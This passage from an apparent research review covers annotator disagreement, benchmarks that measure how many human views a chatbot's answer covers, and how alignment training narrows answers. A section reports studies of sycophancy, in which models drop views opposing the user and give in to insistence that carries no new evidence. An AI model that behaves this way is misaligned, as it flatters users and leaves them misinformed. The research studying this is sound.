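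The study also offers evidence on whether an unpopular reading is likely to be mistaken. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked all 878 labels by how suspicious they looked and checked how many of the top 100 were errors. A random ranking would put about 15 errors in the top 100. There were 35 when labels were ranked by how few of the 100 crowd workers had chosen them, 47 when they were ranked by approvals from the three other annotators, who had read the explanations, and 46 when they were ranked by GPT-4, a 2023 language model that also saw the explanations. Three trained people who had read the reasons therefore identified errors better than 100 crowd workers' votes did. Similarly, that only ten readers took the office message as sincere praise is some evidence that they made a mistake, but we would learn more by asking a few of them why they read it that way.

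### Slips and habits

An annotator can also be wrong, or unusual, in the same way every time. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a model from survey research and psychological testing to deal with this. In its simplest form, the label that annotator *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t* is

label = true value of *j* + difficulty of *j* + habit of *i* + momentary slip

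Raters may disagree because an item is difficult, because a rater has a consistent habit, or because a rater slips. "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" would trouble anybody, because "that can talk" could grammatically describe the bird or the cage. A habit might be a tendency to hear sarcasm everywhere, or a lack of medical knowledge that leads someone to reject a true claim about vitamin D every time they see it. A slip comes from tiredness or distraction and may be gone the next day. Habits and slips can look the same until someone asks the same rater again.

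Chew and colleagues fitted an extended version of the model to the VariErr data and found evidence for all of these components. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) supports this finding. It shows that the four VariErr annotators used the three labels in different proportions and that some pairs agreed much more often than others, a pattern that hard items alone would not produce.

A rater's consistency is limited evidence that their reading is sound, because someone who misunderstood the instructions on the first day will repeat the mistake until somebody points it out. Chew and colleagues allow for tasks in which the true value differs from person to person, and they offer a statistical check on whether a task's labels look as if they come from one shared answer or many. Because this check covers only patterns in the labels and not the reasons behind them, some newer datasets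 collect those reasons throughout. *Introducing corpora Hlava Cor and Hlava AD* (2026) presents two collections in which annotators comment on each decision about, for example, which expressions in a text refer to the same thing.

### Why people prefer different answers

The comparisons used to train chatbots are messier than natural language inference tasks. Zhang and colleagues read examples of these comparisons to look for the causes of disagreement. They counted a pair of responses as divergent if annotators disagreed about which was better, unless no annotator had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 were divergent.

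They studied 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and identified ten causes of disagreement. The table gives the share of diverging pairs in which each cause appeared. A pair can have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
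| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| One kind of refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Only the disagreements over unclear requests are about interpretation in the narrow sense. One user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", referring to a database program. One response introduced itself as a server and described its good qualities, while the other printed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are sensible readings. Much of the remaining disagreement is about taste. Someone who wants 50 words about necklaces instead of 350 has a real preference, and a developer would be wrong to discard it as noise, but annotators who disagree about length haven't interpreted the request differently. The study is therefore strong evidence against treating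 disagreement as error, but weaker evidence that people interpret requests differently.

The last row is ambiguous too. It covers faults in the responses, such as invented facts, which some annotators may have missed and others noticed but forgiven. Only those who missed them made a mistake. When three of the researchers independently classified 50 new pairs from each dataset, their agreement on why annotators had disagreed was moderate (0.59 and 0.58, where 1 is perfect).

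Zhang and colleagues then gave the same kinds of pairs to an automated judge, which could name a winner or declare a tie. In MultiPref, the judge named a winner in 73.1% of the pairs on which annotators agreed and 73.8% of those on which they diverged. In HelpSteer2, it named a winner less often when annotators diverged (57.3%) than when they agreed (64.6%), but this difference disappeared for pairs where annotators on both sides had strong preferences (65.0%).

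Picking the majority's favourite in a three-to-one split would be defensible if the judge's verdicts also warned that the vote was close, but they didn't. On unclear requests, the judge also favoured responses that set out several possible answers, giving them an average of 8.48 out of 10, against 6.94 for responses that asked the user to clarify. Zhang and colleagues also examined the most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. They found six unclear requests to which some model had replied with a clarifying question, and that reply lost in five of them. Six cases prove little, but the pattern matters for requests such as "Nice work, genius" pasted in without context. Asking who sent it is probably the best reply, but a model trained on such a judge's verdicts would learn not to ask.

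The experiments date from 2024, and newer judges may do better. Running a judge several times isn't an easy solution to the problem. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier found that judges gave the same output different scores on different runs, and in the worst case the scores were almost arbitrary.

### Predicting who will hear irony

Disagreement among raters can be predicted only if it isn't mostly noise. The Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi) competitions test whether it can be. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third edition, in which 15 teams submitted predictions on four datasets. One was VariErr, and another held 500 pairs of questions that annotators had scored for similarity of meaning. The other two contain examples similar to the office message.

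The irony dataset has 18,778 short exchanges from Twitter and Reddit in nine languages. For each exchange, about five of 506 crowd workers judged whether the reply was ironic. In one example, a person writes "Oh dear", another answers that it's ok because wine has fixed everything, and all three raters judged the answer ironic. The sarcasm dataset has 7,036 replies to imagined situations. Four to six observers rated each reply from 1 (not at all sarcastic) to 6 (completely sarcastic). One reply, a "hi" in answer to a "hi" from someone called Steve, received ratings of 1, 3, 1 and 2.

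Teams could predict the spread of ratings for each item, each person's rating, or both. The organisers compared these predictions with a crude method that always gives the most frequent answer from the training data. The table restates the irony distances as the share of ratings that would have to change.

| What teams had to predict | Measure | Best team | Most frequent answer |
|---|---|---|---|
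| Irony: spread of ratings | Share of ratings misplaced | 21% | 26% |
| Irony: each person's rating | Share of ratings wrong | 28.9% | 31.6% |
| Sarcasm: spread of ratings | Scale points each rating is off | 0.75 | 1.17 |
| Sarcasm: each person's rating | Average miss, as a share of the scale | 16% | 24% |

The sarcasm results show that a fair part of the disagreement follows a pattern, but the irony results are less encouraging. The best system improved on the crude method by less than three percentage points when it predicted individuals, and no other team did significantly better than the crude method. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the large number of annotators may be the reason. That explanation doesn't fit the sarcasm data very well, because those data came from more people (872), who each gave about 37 ratings, compared with 186 each for irony. A yes-or-no question like the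 irony one also gives a system less to work with, since it can't get partial credit for a near miss.

The winning system, by Taylor Sorensen and Yejin Choi, used a language model first trained on more than 40 other datasets with recorded disagreement. To predict a person's rating, the model read as many of that person's earlier ratings as would fit in its input. When Sorensen and Choi removed parts of the system one at a time, they found that its predictions depended heavily on the earlier ratings and hardly at all on the raters' demographic details. Another team's smaller model did predict better when given nationality and ethnicity. Still, if past judgments predict a person's interpretation so much better than group membership does, a chatbot would do better to ask users for their views than to tailor its answers to their age or gender.

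Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data. The scores therefore measure how well a system learns the habits of annotators in its training data, and a chatbot would probably do worse with a new user who has no history.

### What a 50–50 split can mean

Most of these datasets record one answer per person per item, so they don't show when someone finds two answers reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, model how much information this loses. Suppose 100 people answer the question "Is this message hostile?" with yes or no. In the model, each answer results from three steps.

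First, each person has a **stable response set**, which contains every answer they would consistently endorse on careful reflection. It can be yes alone, no alone, or both. Second, **error** may change the set. A reader who skims might miss the teasing interpretation and consider only yes. Third, anyone whose set still contains both answers makes a **forced choice** between them, and the model gives the probability of each pick.

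Leaving error aside for a moment, let *y* be the share of people who accept only yes, *b* the share who accept both, and *f* the chance that someone who accepts both picks yes. Then

share answering yes = *y* + *f* × *b*

Very different groups can produce the same result, as these three hypothetical ones do.

| Accept only yes | Accept only no | Accept both | Chance of picking yes if both | Recorded answers | Would accept yes / no |
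|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | – | 50–50 | 50 / 50 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 1/2 | 50–50 | 100 / 100 |
| 30 | 10 | 60 | 1/3 | 50–50 | 90 / 70 |

The top and middle rows have identical records. In the top row, readers are split into two opposing camps, so half will think a chatbot's answer is wrong whatever it says. In the middle row, everyone finds both answers reasonable, so either would satisfy all of them. Mistakes can also skew the records. If ten people in the middle row overlook the teasing interpretation, those ten answer yes, the other 90 divide evenly, and the result is 55 to 45. This looks like a slight majority for hostility, even though nobody in the group would rule out either answer on reflection.

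Guerdan and colleagues prove that collecting more answers of the same kind can't solve this. Even someone who knew *f* exactly would have one equation and two unknowns, *y* and *b*. The number of unknowns grows quickly with the number of options. If the options are hostile, teasing and praise, a forced choice yields three shares, but there are seven possible response sets. The shares reveal the sets only if the task is "fully specified", meaning that every possible set has an option of its own. A yes-or-no question meets this condition if it includes "maybe" and raters are told to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. Even then, the sets include raters' errors, and separating those out takes something like VariErr's second round.

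Forced-choice data can mislead evaluators who use it to choose an automated judge, because people and models may accept the same answers but break ties differently. For a comment that could be labeled either "toxic" or "not toxic", a human rater who accepts both labels might usually pick "not toxic", while a model that also accepts both usually picks "toxic". Forced-choice scores would then count this as disagreement, even though the rater and the model accept the same answers. A model can also match people's picks while accepting quite different sets of answers.

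The published study covers nine commercial language models, used as judges on 11 rating tasks for qualities such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. Guerdan and colleagues identified the judge each validation method would select, then tested how well it decided which outputs to suppress and how well it estimated how common a property is. Judges chosen by standard validation performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets (34% in an early version of the study). In a version with eight models, forced choice ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh on a toxicity task, but Sonnet's decisions about what to suppress were 30% less consistent with human decisions than Mistral Small's.

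These are worst cases, and on some tasks both methods picked the same judge. Guerdan and colleagues collected response sets only from the models, asking each one ten times per item in both formats. They assumed the human sets, varying the chance that a rater who picked the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. When that chance was below about 20 to 30%, a score that compares the full spread of forced choices selected judges nearly as good as those chosen with response sets. How much the problem matters therefore depends on how often real raters find both answers reasonable, which the study doesn't measure.

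In the simulations, a sample of only 100 items with both forced-choice and response-set ratings was enough to correct most of the distortion in the rest. Response sets also let the person using the judge decide how to treat ambiguous comments, which under forced choice depends on how each rater breaks ties. One moderator may want to remove any comment that is toxic on some reasonable reading, while another may want to remove only those that are toxic on every reasonable reading.

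### Instructions that invite disagreement or suppress it

The wording of a question can create or remove much of the disagreement among raters, as Paul Röttger and colleagues pointed out in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2022). Under **prescriptive** guidelines, annotators apply a single view set out in the guidelines, even if they disagree with it, while under **descriptive** guidelines they give their own view. Röttger and colleagues urge dataset builders to choose one approach openly, because nobody can interpret the disagreement in a dataset that mixes them.

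Suppose the hundred readers get the descriptive question "Do you find this message hostile?" and split 60 to 40. A second hundred get the prescriptive rule "Mark a message as hostile if, taken sarcastically, it would insult the recipient's intelligence." Nearly all of them should mark it hostile, including those who are sure it was a joke. Some company moderators need this consistency because employees should be able to predict how a rule will apply. But the rule leaves readers' opinions of the message unchanged, so the second result is not evidence that people agree about it.

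The type of guideline also determines what counts as an error. An annotator who ignores a prescriptive rule has made a mistake, even if the label is a sincere opinion. With descriptive guidelines, the only mistakes are failures to record one's own view, and the annotator is the best judge of those. This may be why VariErr's two tests gave such different totals. Letting people withdraw their own labels suits a descriptive task, while letting colleagues reject them makes more sense if everyone is supposed to apply the same definition of entailment. Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a "maybe" option, which sets how raters report uncertainty but leaves the judgment to them.

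Agreement also varies with the question, even when the material stays the same. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer, 2025) used human answers to five questions about 300 posts that TikTok had removed, all related to a German state election. On a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, annotators' agreement was 0.81 on whether a post was political and 0.74 on whether it concerned the state of Saxony, but only 0.48 on whether it was intolerant and 0.38 on whether it was the kind of entertainment that encourages reflection. A set of posts therefore can't be described as "ambiguous" or "clear" without saying what people had to decide about them. The study doesn't directly test Röttger and colleagues' contrast, which would require asking the same question under two sets of guidelines.

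### Sound reasons and absent readers

Even in a well-designed study, ratings record only what people accept. Weber-Genzel and colleagues can report that three colleagues found an explanation convincing, but four people with the same training can all find a bad explanation convincing. To show that a reading is well founded, someone has to assess the evidence for it, as Dworkin's scholars do with *David Copperfield*, rather than count approvals. The sarcasm data allow a partial check because the people who wrote the replies also rated how sarcastic they were, so researchers can compare observers' interpretations with what the writers say they meant. This comparison doesn't settle whether a reply was rude.

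Small panels also miss uncommon readings. In *Yor-Sarc* (2026), a dataset for detecting sarcasm in Yoruba, all three annotators agreed on 83.9% of items. That figure could mean that sarcasm is often clear to everyone, or that about 6% of readers would dissent on every item, since a panel of three would usually include none of them.

A larger panel gives a more precise estimate only for the kind of people it recruits. Crowd workers who rate an office message are nearly always strangers to the sender. Hiring a thousand more of them would show very precisely how strangers read the message, but not how the sender's colleagues would read it.

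## Tests of how many human views a model's answer covers

A test of coverage compares a chatbot's answer only with the views its panel supplied, so a panel that leaves out the sender's colleagues also limits what the test can show about the chatbot. The test measures how many of the panel's views one answer represents. The largest study so far put this question to the people whose views were being tested.

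### Asking people whether an answer represents them

Poole-Dayan and colleagues built a benchmark called OvertonBench around their definition of coverage. They recruited 1,208 people to match the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each person got three of the 60 questions, so each question went to about 60 people. Fifteen questions were political, such as whether to tighten gun control. The other 45 were about values and everyday life, such as "Is piracy theft?" and whether it is wrong to leave a dog outside all the time.

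For each question, participants wrote a short opinion, read answers from eight language models and rated each one from 1 to 5 on "To what extent is your perspective represented in this response?" Then they voted on at least ten opinions other people had written. Each group of people who voted alike counts as one view, and an answer covers that view if the group's average rating of the answer is at least 4. A model's score is the share of views its answers cover, averaged over the questions and adjusted for how hard each question is.

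The eight models, all from 2025 or slightly earlier, scored between 0.35 (Google's Gemma 3-27B) and 0.42 (DeepSeek V3). People formed nearly eight groups per question on average, so a typical answer represented roughly three of them. The table compares the scores with some reference points.

| Answer | Every view counts equally | Views weighted by number of holders |
|---|---|---|
| Covers one view only (the largest, in the weighted column) | 0.169 | 0.524 |
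| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Best model (DeepSeek V3) | 0.417 | 0.530 |
| All eight models' answers pooled | 0.687 | 0.768 |
| Covers every view | 1 | 1 |

The pooled score counts a view as covered if any of the eight answers covered it, so someone who read all eight would still miss nearly a third of the views. In the weighted column, an answer that satisfied only the largest group on each question would score 0.524. Seven of the eight models scored lower, often failing to satisfy even the most common view.

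Gun control, the earlier six-view example of weighting, is an extreme case. OpenAI's o4-mini covered the largest view and the small mixed one, so it scored 0.33 unweighted and 0.66 weighted, as calculated earlier. The other seven models covered no group and scored zero on both measures. A zero means that no group's average rating reached 4, though some people may still have felt represented. An answer that politely summarises both sides could average 3 in every group.

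The ranking of models also depends on the questions. o4-mini scored highest on political questions (0.358) and DeepSeek V3 lowest (0.219). On questions about values and everyday life, DeepSeek V3 scored highest (0.492) and o4-mini second lowest (0.395). Across all 60 questions, only Gemma's unweighted score differed reliably from the average. The evidence that every model leaves out most views is therefore much stronger than the evidence about which model leaves out the fewest.

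### Views held by one person

Some of the missing views belong to very few people. On a poster about the benchmark, Poole-Dayan and colleagues give the example of a question about carbon emissions. Forty-nine people want strict rules, three want rules balanced against the economy and eight want companies left alone. The o4-mini answer supports strict rules, so it covers the view of the 49. The Llama 4 Maverick answer supports a balanced approach, so it covers the view of the three. Both score 1/3 when each view counts equally, but when views are weighted by how many people hold them, o4-mini scores 0.82 and Llama 4 Maverick scores 0.05.

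The paper's full results list four groups for this question, not three, and the weighted scores (0.803 and 0.049) fit a fourth group with a single member. That one person makes up a quarter of the unweighted score. On a question about whether Russia is an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered four of the eight views, but only 6.8% of participants held those four, which works out at four people out of 59, one per view. Tiny groups don't look rare on the political questions, where about 60 people formed 17 groups over police funding and 19 over firing government workers, although Poole-Dayan and colleagues describe such groups as rare.

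Averaging makes this worse, because people who share a view often disagree about whether an answer represents it. Suppose that 30% of a view's holders would rate an answer 5, 30% would rate it 4, 20% would rate it 3, and the rest would split evenly between 2 and 1. The average is 3.6. A group with one member has a 60% chance of reaching the threshold of 4 and counting as covered. A group with 36 members has only about a 3% chance, because its average will almost certainly be close to 3.6, even though the answer serves both groups equally well.

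The arithmetic suggests that models so often miss the biggest view because a large group's average rating is steadier than a small group's, and therefore falls short more reliably when the group's members are divided. Poole-Dayan and colleagues offer a slightly different explanation, that ratings in large groups may be "noisier". Under their formal definition, a view is covered if most of its holders feel represented, which would largely remove the problem. In this example 60% of holders give a 4 or 5, so the large group would usually pass.

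A check on the choice of threshold lowered it in steps to 3.6, and the top three models stayed the same. But at a typical lower threshold, about five of the 28 pairs of models swapped places, which is another reason not to give small gaps between models much weight.

Although there are many groups, each is fairly coherent. People approved of 85% of the statements by others in their own group and disapproved of only 6%. But they also approved of 49% of the statements from other groups. Many of the groups are evidently not opposed to each other, and someone in one group may be quite happy with an answer that expresses another group's opinion. An answer can then cover several views by making one broadly acceptable point, which is harder to call pluralism.

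People around the world wrote the questions about everyday life, but only Americans answered them. Two of the questions were whether children should look after their parents in old age and how old a child should be before a parent gives them alcohol. Participants in Italy or India would probably have formed different groups, so Wu and Bodhwani want a benchmark's makers to record who judged each view reasonable. Each question also had only about 60 participants, so a view held by 2% of Americans has a 30% chance of being missed altogether.

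### Coverage against political neutrality

Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared coverage scores with an earlier study's measure of slant, for the seven models and 15 political questions that the two studies shared. They found some evidence that models with higher coverage tend to seem more slanted (a correlation of −0.41). The o4-mini model had the highest coverage on these questions, and the earlier study ranked it as the second most slanted model overall.

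They explain that an answer can seem neutral because it is generic and represents hardly anyone. The carbon question suggests another reason, which is that an answer to such a question can have high coverage without presenting several views. The o4-mini answer took a side, and readers on the other side would probably call it slanted. But it covered one of the three views, as many as the balanced answer did, and most of the participants held that view.

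The correlation is weak evidence because it comes from only seven models. With so few, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong more than a third of the time. It is enough to show that neither measure can replace the other, but not that developers must sacrifice one to improve the other.

### Letting a model predict the ratings

The study needed nearly 29,000 human ratings for its eight models, or about 3,600 for each, and collecting that many for every new model would be slow and expensive. Poole-Dayan and colleagues therefore tested whether Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict the ratings for the 15 political questions. They gave it each participant's written opinion and ratings of other models' answers, and it predicted how the participant would rate a new answer. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, only slightly better than the 0.70 from averaging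 the participant's other ratings.

The paper nevertheless reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between human and automated scores. To get this figure, the researchers replaced the human ratings of one model at a time with predictions and kept the human ratings of the other seven, so most of each ranking was bound to agree with the human ranking. Ranking all eight models by predicted scores alone lowers the correlation to about 0.26. Much of the drop comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the judge ranked first and people ranked seventh. Without that model, the correlation is about 0.68.

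Later models have been scored only by the judge. On the political questions it gave Grok-4 0.348, GPT-5.1 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.188, against 0.362 for o4-mini. The judge is itself a Gemini model, but it did not favour its own family, since it scored Gemini 3 Pro lower than every other model. Its error on Claude was 0.10, and the best and worst models in the human ratings were only 0.14 apart, so its scores can't be used to rank the newer models reliably. The new scores fall in or near the old range and give no sign of a large gain in coverage. These three models also date from 2025, and the project's page still lists only the original eight.

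### Views found in ordinary writing

OvertonBench uses opinions that people gave when asked. Other researchers have used opinions that people had already published for their own reasons, which provides far more text but less control over who wrote it.

In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues use about 1,200 threads from three Reddit communities on economics, politics and personal disputes. Their method, PLURALEVAL, splits comments into single claims, groups claims that make the same point, and writes a summary of each group. The researchers then ask a model to list, say, ten opinions that people might hold about the situation. An automated judge checks which group summaries the list expresses.

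Two people checked 100 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 80%. Most of its mistakes were lenient, accepting an opinion on the same topic that differed subtly. The researchers replied to a reviewer that this leniency affects all models, so comparisons between them still hold. That seems safe when comparing one model under two conditions, but less so when comparing different models, because a lenient judge raises scores more for a model that writes vague sentences on the right topic. *PERSPECTRA* reports that models also tend to misread concessions. An answer such as "he may have been joking, but this is an insult" mentions teasing only to dismiss it, and a judge that misses the "but" could credit the answer with both readings.

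Reviewers also asked whether people would find answers with higher PLURALEVAL scores more pluralistic. The researchers had not tested this, and answered that a person could only judge it by knowing every view in the crowd. OvertonBench avoids this problem by asking each participant only about their own view. PLURALEVAL therefore measures whether a view appears in the answer, whereas OvertonBench measures whether the people who hold that view feel represented by it. Reddit users are also an unusual population, so the researchers agreed to describe their results as specific to Reddit.

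Book reviews are closer to interpretation in the ordinary sense. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) compared Goodreads users' reviews of 100 books with reviews of the same books by five language models. They grouped sentences by what they discuss, such as a character or the ending, and described each review by its mix of sentence groups. They then sorted the mixes for each book into five clusters and called each cluster a perspective.

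The best setup for covering topics was a version of Gemini 2.5 told to write each review as a different invented person. It covered 97.9% of the sentence groups, but a group counts as covered if it appears just once in the whole batch. If 10% of human reviewers complain about the ending and only 1% of the model's reviews do, a batch of 100 model reviews still has a 63% chance of including the complaint. The model did raise rarer topics less often than people do.

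At the level of whole reviews, the gap was much wider. The same setup covered only 33.8% of the perspectives, and no setup exceeded 52%, while reviews from held-out human reviewers covered 97.6%. The model's reviews mentioned nearly everything that readers mention, but nearly all of them combined these points in one or two ways. The model's star ratings also varied less. Human reviewers gave an average of 3.5 stars with a standard deviation of 1.3, while a small version of GPT-4.1 with a plain instruction gave an average of 4.1 stars with a standard deviation of under 0.6.

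Some of the gap in perspectives may come from the method. Majer and colleagues count sentences in each group, so a long review and a short one that make the same points in the same proportions may end up in different clusters. If the model writes reviews of similar length, that alone will make it seem more uniform. A review's mix of topics also doesn't fully capture its interpretation, because two reviewers can discuss the same ending at equal length and disagree about what it means.

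In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) convert each text into a point in a mathematical space, where texts with similar meanings lie close together, instead of sorting texts into categories. A human text counts as reached if at least one model text falls within a set distance of it. In their illustration, four people suggest uses for a rope: lasso cattle, lasso cows and steer, make a swing, and wear it as a belt. A model suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing and using the rope as a lash. The model's answers reach three of the four human ideas, and two of its three ideas lie near a human one.

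Researchers tested five fairly small open models on uses for a rope, lists of unrelated nouns and Harry Potter fan fiction. Because no finite sample covers everything, they also measured how much of one human sample a second human sample covered. For the fan fiction, the second sample covered 89% of the human texts, and the models covered 47% on average. For rope uses, the figures were 89% and 35%. Sampling more randomly from the models increased their coverage but also produced more outputs unlike anything a person wrote.

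The models fell furthest behind on unusual texts. They covered stories with familiar characters, places and dialogue better than stories with fragmentary prose or characters from outside the Harry Potter books. Fan fiction is a loose kind of interpretation, in which writers decide what a character is like or which relationships the books imply, so the models may have missed interpretations as well as stories. But the comparison is uneven, because the models followed a short instruction to write a Harry Potter story of 200 to 250 words, while the fans had written for a community with its own habits. The size of the gap also depends on how close two texts must be to count as a match. For the stories, the models' coverage was between 36% and 70% of people's, depending on the distance Yang and colleagues chose. When people and automated judges compared pairs of stories that counted as close,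 they found the events clearly similar in only about a third.

Such figures are better for measuring how much is missing than for identifying what is missing. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) make this criticism of research on model diversity in general in *Narrowing the Horizon*. They propose counting how often models mention each topic, and try it with 48 topics in answers about how to deal with climate change. An overall score, by contrast, would be the same whether a model had dropped a fringe idea or one that matters greatly to a particular region.

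### Contract wording and disputed facts

The outcome of a US contract case can depend on how an ordinary English speaker would understand a phrase, and some judges and legal scholars have consulted chatbots to find out. In *Not Ready for the Bench* (2025), Purushothama and colleagues tested this use. They asked models, in several question formats, whether wording applied to a described set of facts, and compared the answers with people's. Changing the format could reverse a model's answer. Agreement with people was weak to moderate and varied widely between models and formats.

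A model that says "covered" in one format and "not covered" in another has a different problem from low coverage. It has given both readings, but only by accident, and a judge who asked once would see just one of them. A single prompt therefore reveals little about how a model reads a clause. When ordinary speakers disagree about what a clause means, the useful answer would tell the judge so.

Models also tend to give one answer when facts are disputed. *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?* treats some factual questions as having several legitimate answers, depending on which authorities one recognises. Its dataset contains 1,139 disputed claims from Wikidata, an open database. None of the four models tested reliably mentioned the dispute, and letting them reason before answering hurt more than it helped. Coverage here depends more on sources than on opinions, so it should not be measured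 by counting how many people believe each claim.

### When the user has already taken a side

Users who ask about a remark like "Nice work, genius" rarely word their questions as neutrally as benchmark prompts. Someone who is hurt may write, "My colleague insulted me, what should I say?" *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* tested the effect of such framing by adding a statement of the user's own belief to the request. The models' lists of opinions then covered fewer of the crowd's views, and the missing opinions tended to be those that opposed the user. This is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. It is striking here because the request was still for a range of opinions, so a model could have provided one without contradicting anyone.

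The user's belief also affected models' estimates of what other people think. Given two opinions about a personal dispute, GPT-4.1 picked the one with more Reddit votes 77.4% of the time, but only 71.2% of the time when it was also given the user's belief. Someone hurt by a remark who asks "would most people take this as an insult?" may therefore get a less accurate answer than a bystander would.

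The AITA-Flipped dataset tests for the same habit. It contains disputes told twice, once by each party, so a model that tells both narrators they did nothing wrong has sided with whoever was speaking. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that, of the models compared, one trained on varied human preferences made this error least often. That model also blamed both narrators about as often as it cleared both, which suggests that the training had not just made it harsher.

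*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, by Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, extends the argument by calling for pluralism that lasts through a whole conversation, including when the user pushes back. Suppose a chatbot says that the office message might be teasing. If the recipient replies "he has mocked me in front of the team twice this week", that is evidence, and the chatbot should lean towards reading the message as hostile. But "stop hedging, it's an insult" adds no evidence. If the chatbot agrees anyway, it has shown him two readings in total, but he ends the conversation with the same reading he had at the start.

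The paper's measure, the Pluralistic Repair Score, multiplies three numbers for each reply to such pressure and averages the results:

score = S × G × R

S is 1 if the reply presents its view as only one among several, and 0 otherwise. G is 1 if the reply includes a competing view or contrary evidence, and 0 otherwise. R is 1 if the model keeps its position with a justification or changes it for a good reason, ½ if the reasons are mixed, and 0 if it just gives in. The score is the product of these numbers, so a model that keeps its position but never mentions another view still scores zero.

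The researchers wrote 198 two-step conversations on topics such as health, money and work. In each, the user made a claim and then insisted on a stronger version without giving a new reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's position in 73% of them. When it changed its position, three outside annotators judged the change principled 18% of the time and simply giving in 49% of the time. GPT-4o, tested on 100 of the conversations, moved towards the user's position in 81%. Both models resisted most on questions with checkable facts and least on personal and professional matters, which include questions about an office message.

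These results are suggestive, but some of the numbers have problems. Claude's reported average score is 0.21, but it admitted that its view was partial in only 11.6% of its second replies. All other replies score zero by definition, so the average could not exceed 0.116 unless the researchers left out nearly half of the conversations. The annotators also had to record a surrender whenever the reason for a change was unclear, which would tend to overstate surrender, yet the paper calls its figure a lower bound. In a third of the conversations, the user's claim was broadly correct, so moving towards it was not always a bad outcome, even if the user's insistence was a bad reason to do so. The rates at which the models shifted are safer evidence because they do not depend on the scoring formula.

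The argument depends less on the data. A benchmark that asks each question once, in neutral terms, cannot detect a model that drops a view under pressure. Asking again after the user has taken a side is a simple remedy. It is harder to agree on what counts as a good reason for changing one's mind. The paper acknowledges that a rubric that accepts only published research would score the same conversation differently from one that also accepts personal experience or moral intuition. It suggests reporting the score under each standard, which would make disagreements among judges visible.

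## Training experiments that narrow or preserve the range of answers

Testing a finished chatbot can show that it leaves out a view, but not why. The view may have been rare in the text the model learned from, or later training may have pushed it out. To separate these causes, researchers train copies of the same model in different ways and compare them. If the copies differ only in whose ratings they learned from, for example, then the ratings explain any difference in their answers that is too large to be chance. Few experiments so far have isolated a single factor this completely.

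### What alignment training does to variety

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, compared five pairs of small open models. In each pair, one model had been trained on preferences and the other had not. The researchers asked 150 simulated people for the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation", and put every question to them twice. Asking twice helps distinguish people having different ideas about a word from everyone being equally unsure. If everyone is equally unsure, one person's two answers will differ about as much as two people's answers do. The diversity measure is therefore based on the gap between variation among people and variation within each person, and human participants average 15.82 on it.

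In another task, the models answered questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. The researchers then estimated the probability that a population holds more than one concept of a word. Among people, the probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for US politicians.

No model came close to people on colours, and only a few models without preference training came close on similarity. Preference training lowered the colour measure by about 0.5 and the probability of multiple concepts by about 0.08. The effect on colours is small compared with the gap between models and people, so most of that gap must have existed before preference training. Murthy and colleagues had to exclude some "before" models that gave too many invalid answers, including the "before" version of the only model trained on human preferences. All the remaining pairs used preferences produced by AI,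 so they don't show the effect of training on human preferences.

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, reached the more reassuring conclusion that alignment training mainly removes poor answers and gathers several good ones into one response. They compared the base version of Llama 2, which had only learned to predict text, with its chat version, mostly on controversial questions that allow a yes or a no. On these questions, chat answers to the same question overlapped in vocabulary about twice as much as base answers did (0.36 against 0.17, where 1 means identical words), but they were also eleven times as long. The base model mostly answered either yes or no, while the chat model mostly presented both sides. Lake and colleagues also found that most of the material that appeared in a base answer but not in the chat answer was unhelpful.

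GPT-4 judged both what was missing and how helpful it was, so it could easily have counted a rare view as no loss if the base model's answer was clumsy. An answer on gun control can also present "both sides" and still leave out most of the six views that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found.

The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose a base model reads "Nice work, genius" as hostile on 60 runs out of 100, teasing on 30 and sincere on 10. After training, it replies every time that the message could be a dig or a joke. The replies no longer vary across runs, but each now contains two readings instead of one. In the terms defined earlier, the model has lost distributional pluralism and gained Overton pluralism. A colour code can express only one answer, so Murthy and colleagues could have detected only the loss. Simulating the hundred readers would require a spread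 of answers across runs, which longer replies can't restore.

### Why a small majority can take over

The usual training objective helps explain the loss. Besides rewarding high-scoring replies, it penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. If the penalty has weight τ and there are two possible replies, A and B, with scores r_A and r_B, the best the model can do is

odds of A after training = odds of A before training × exp((r_A − r_B) / τ)

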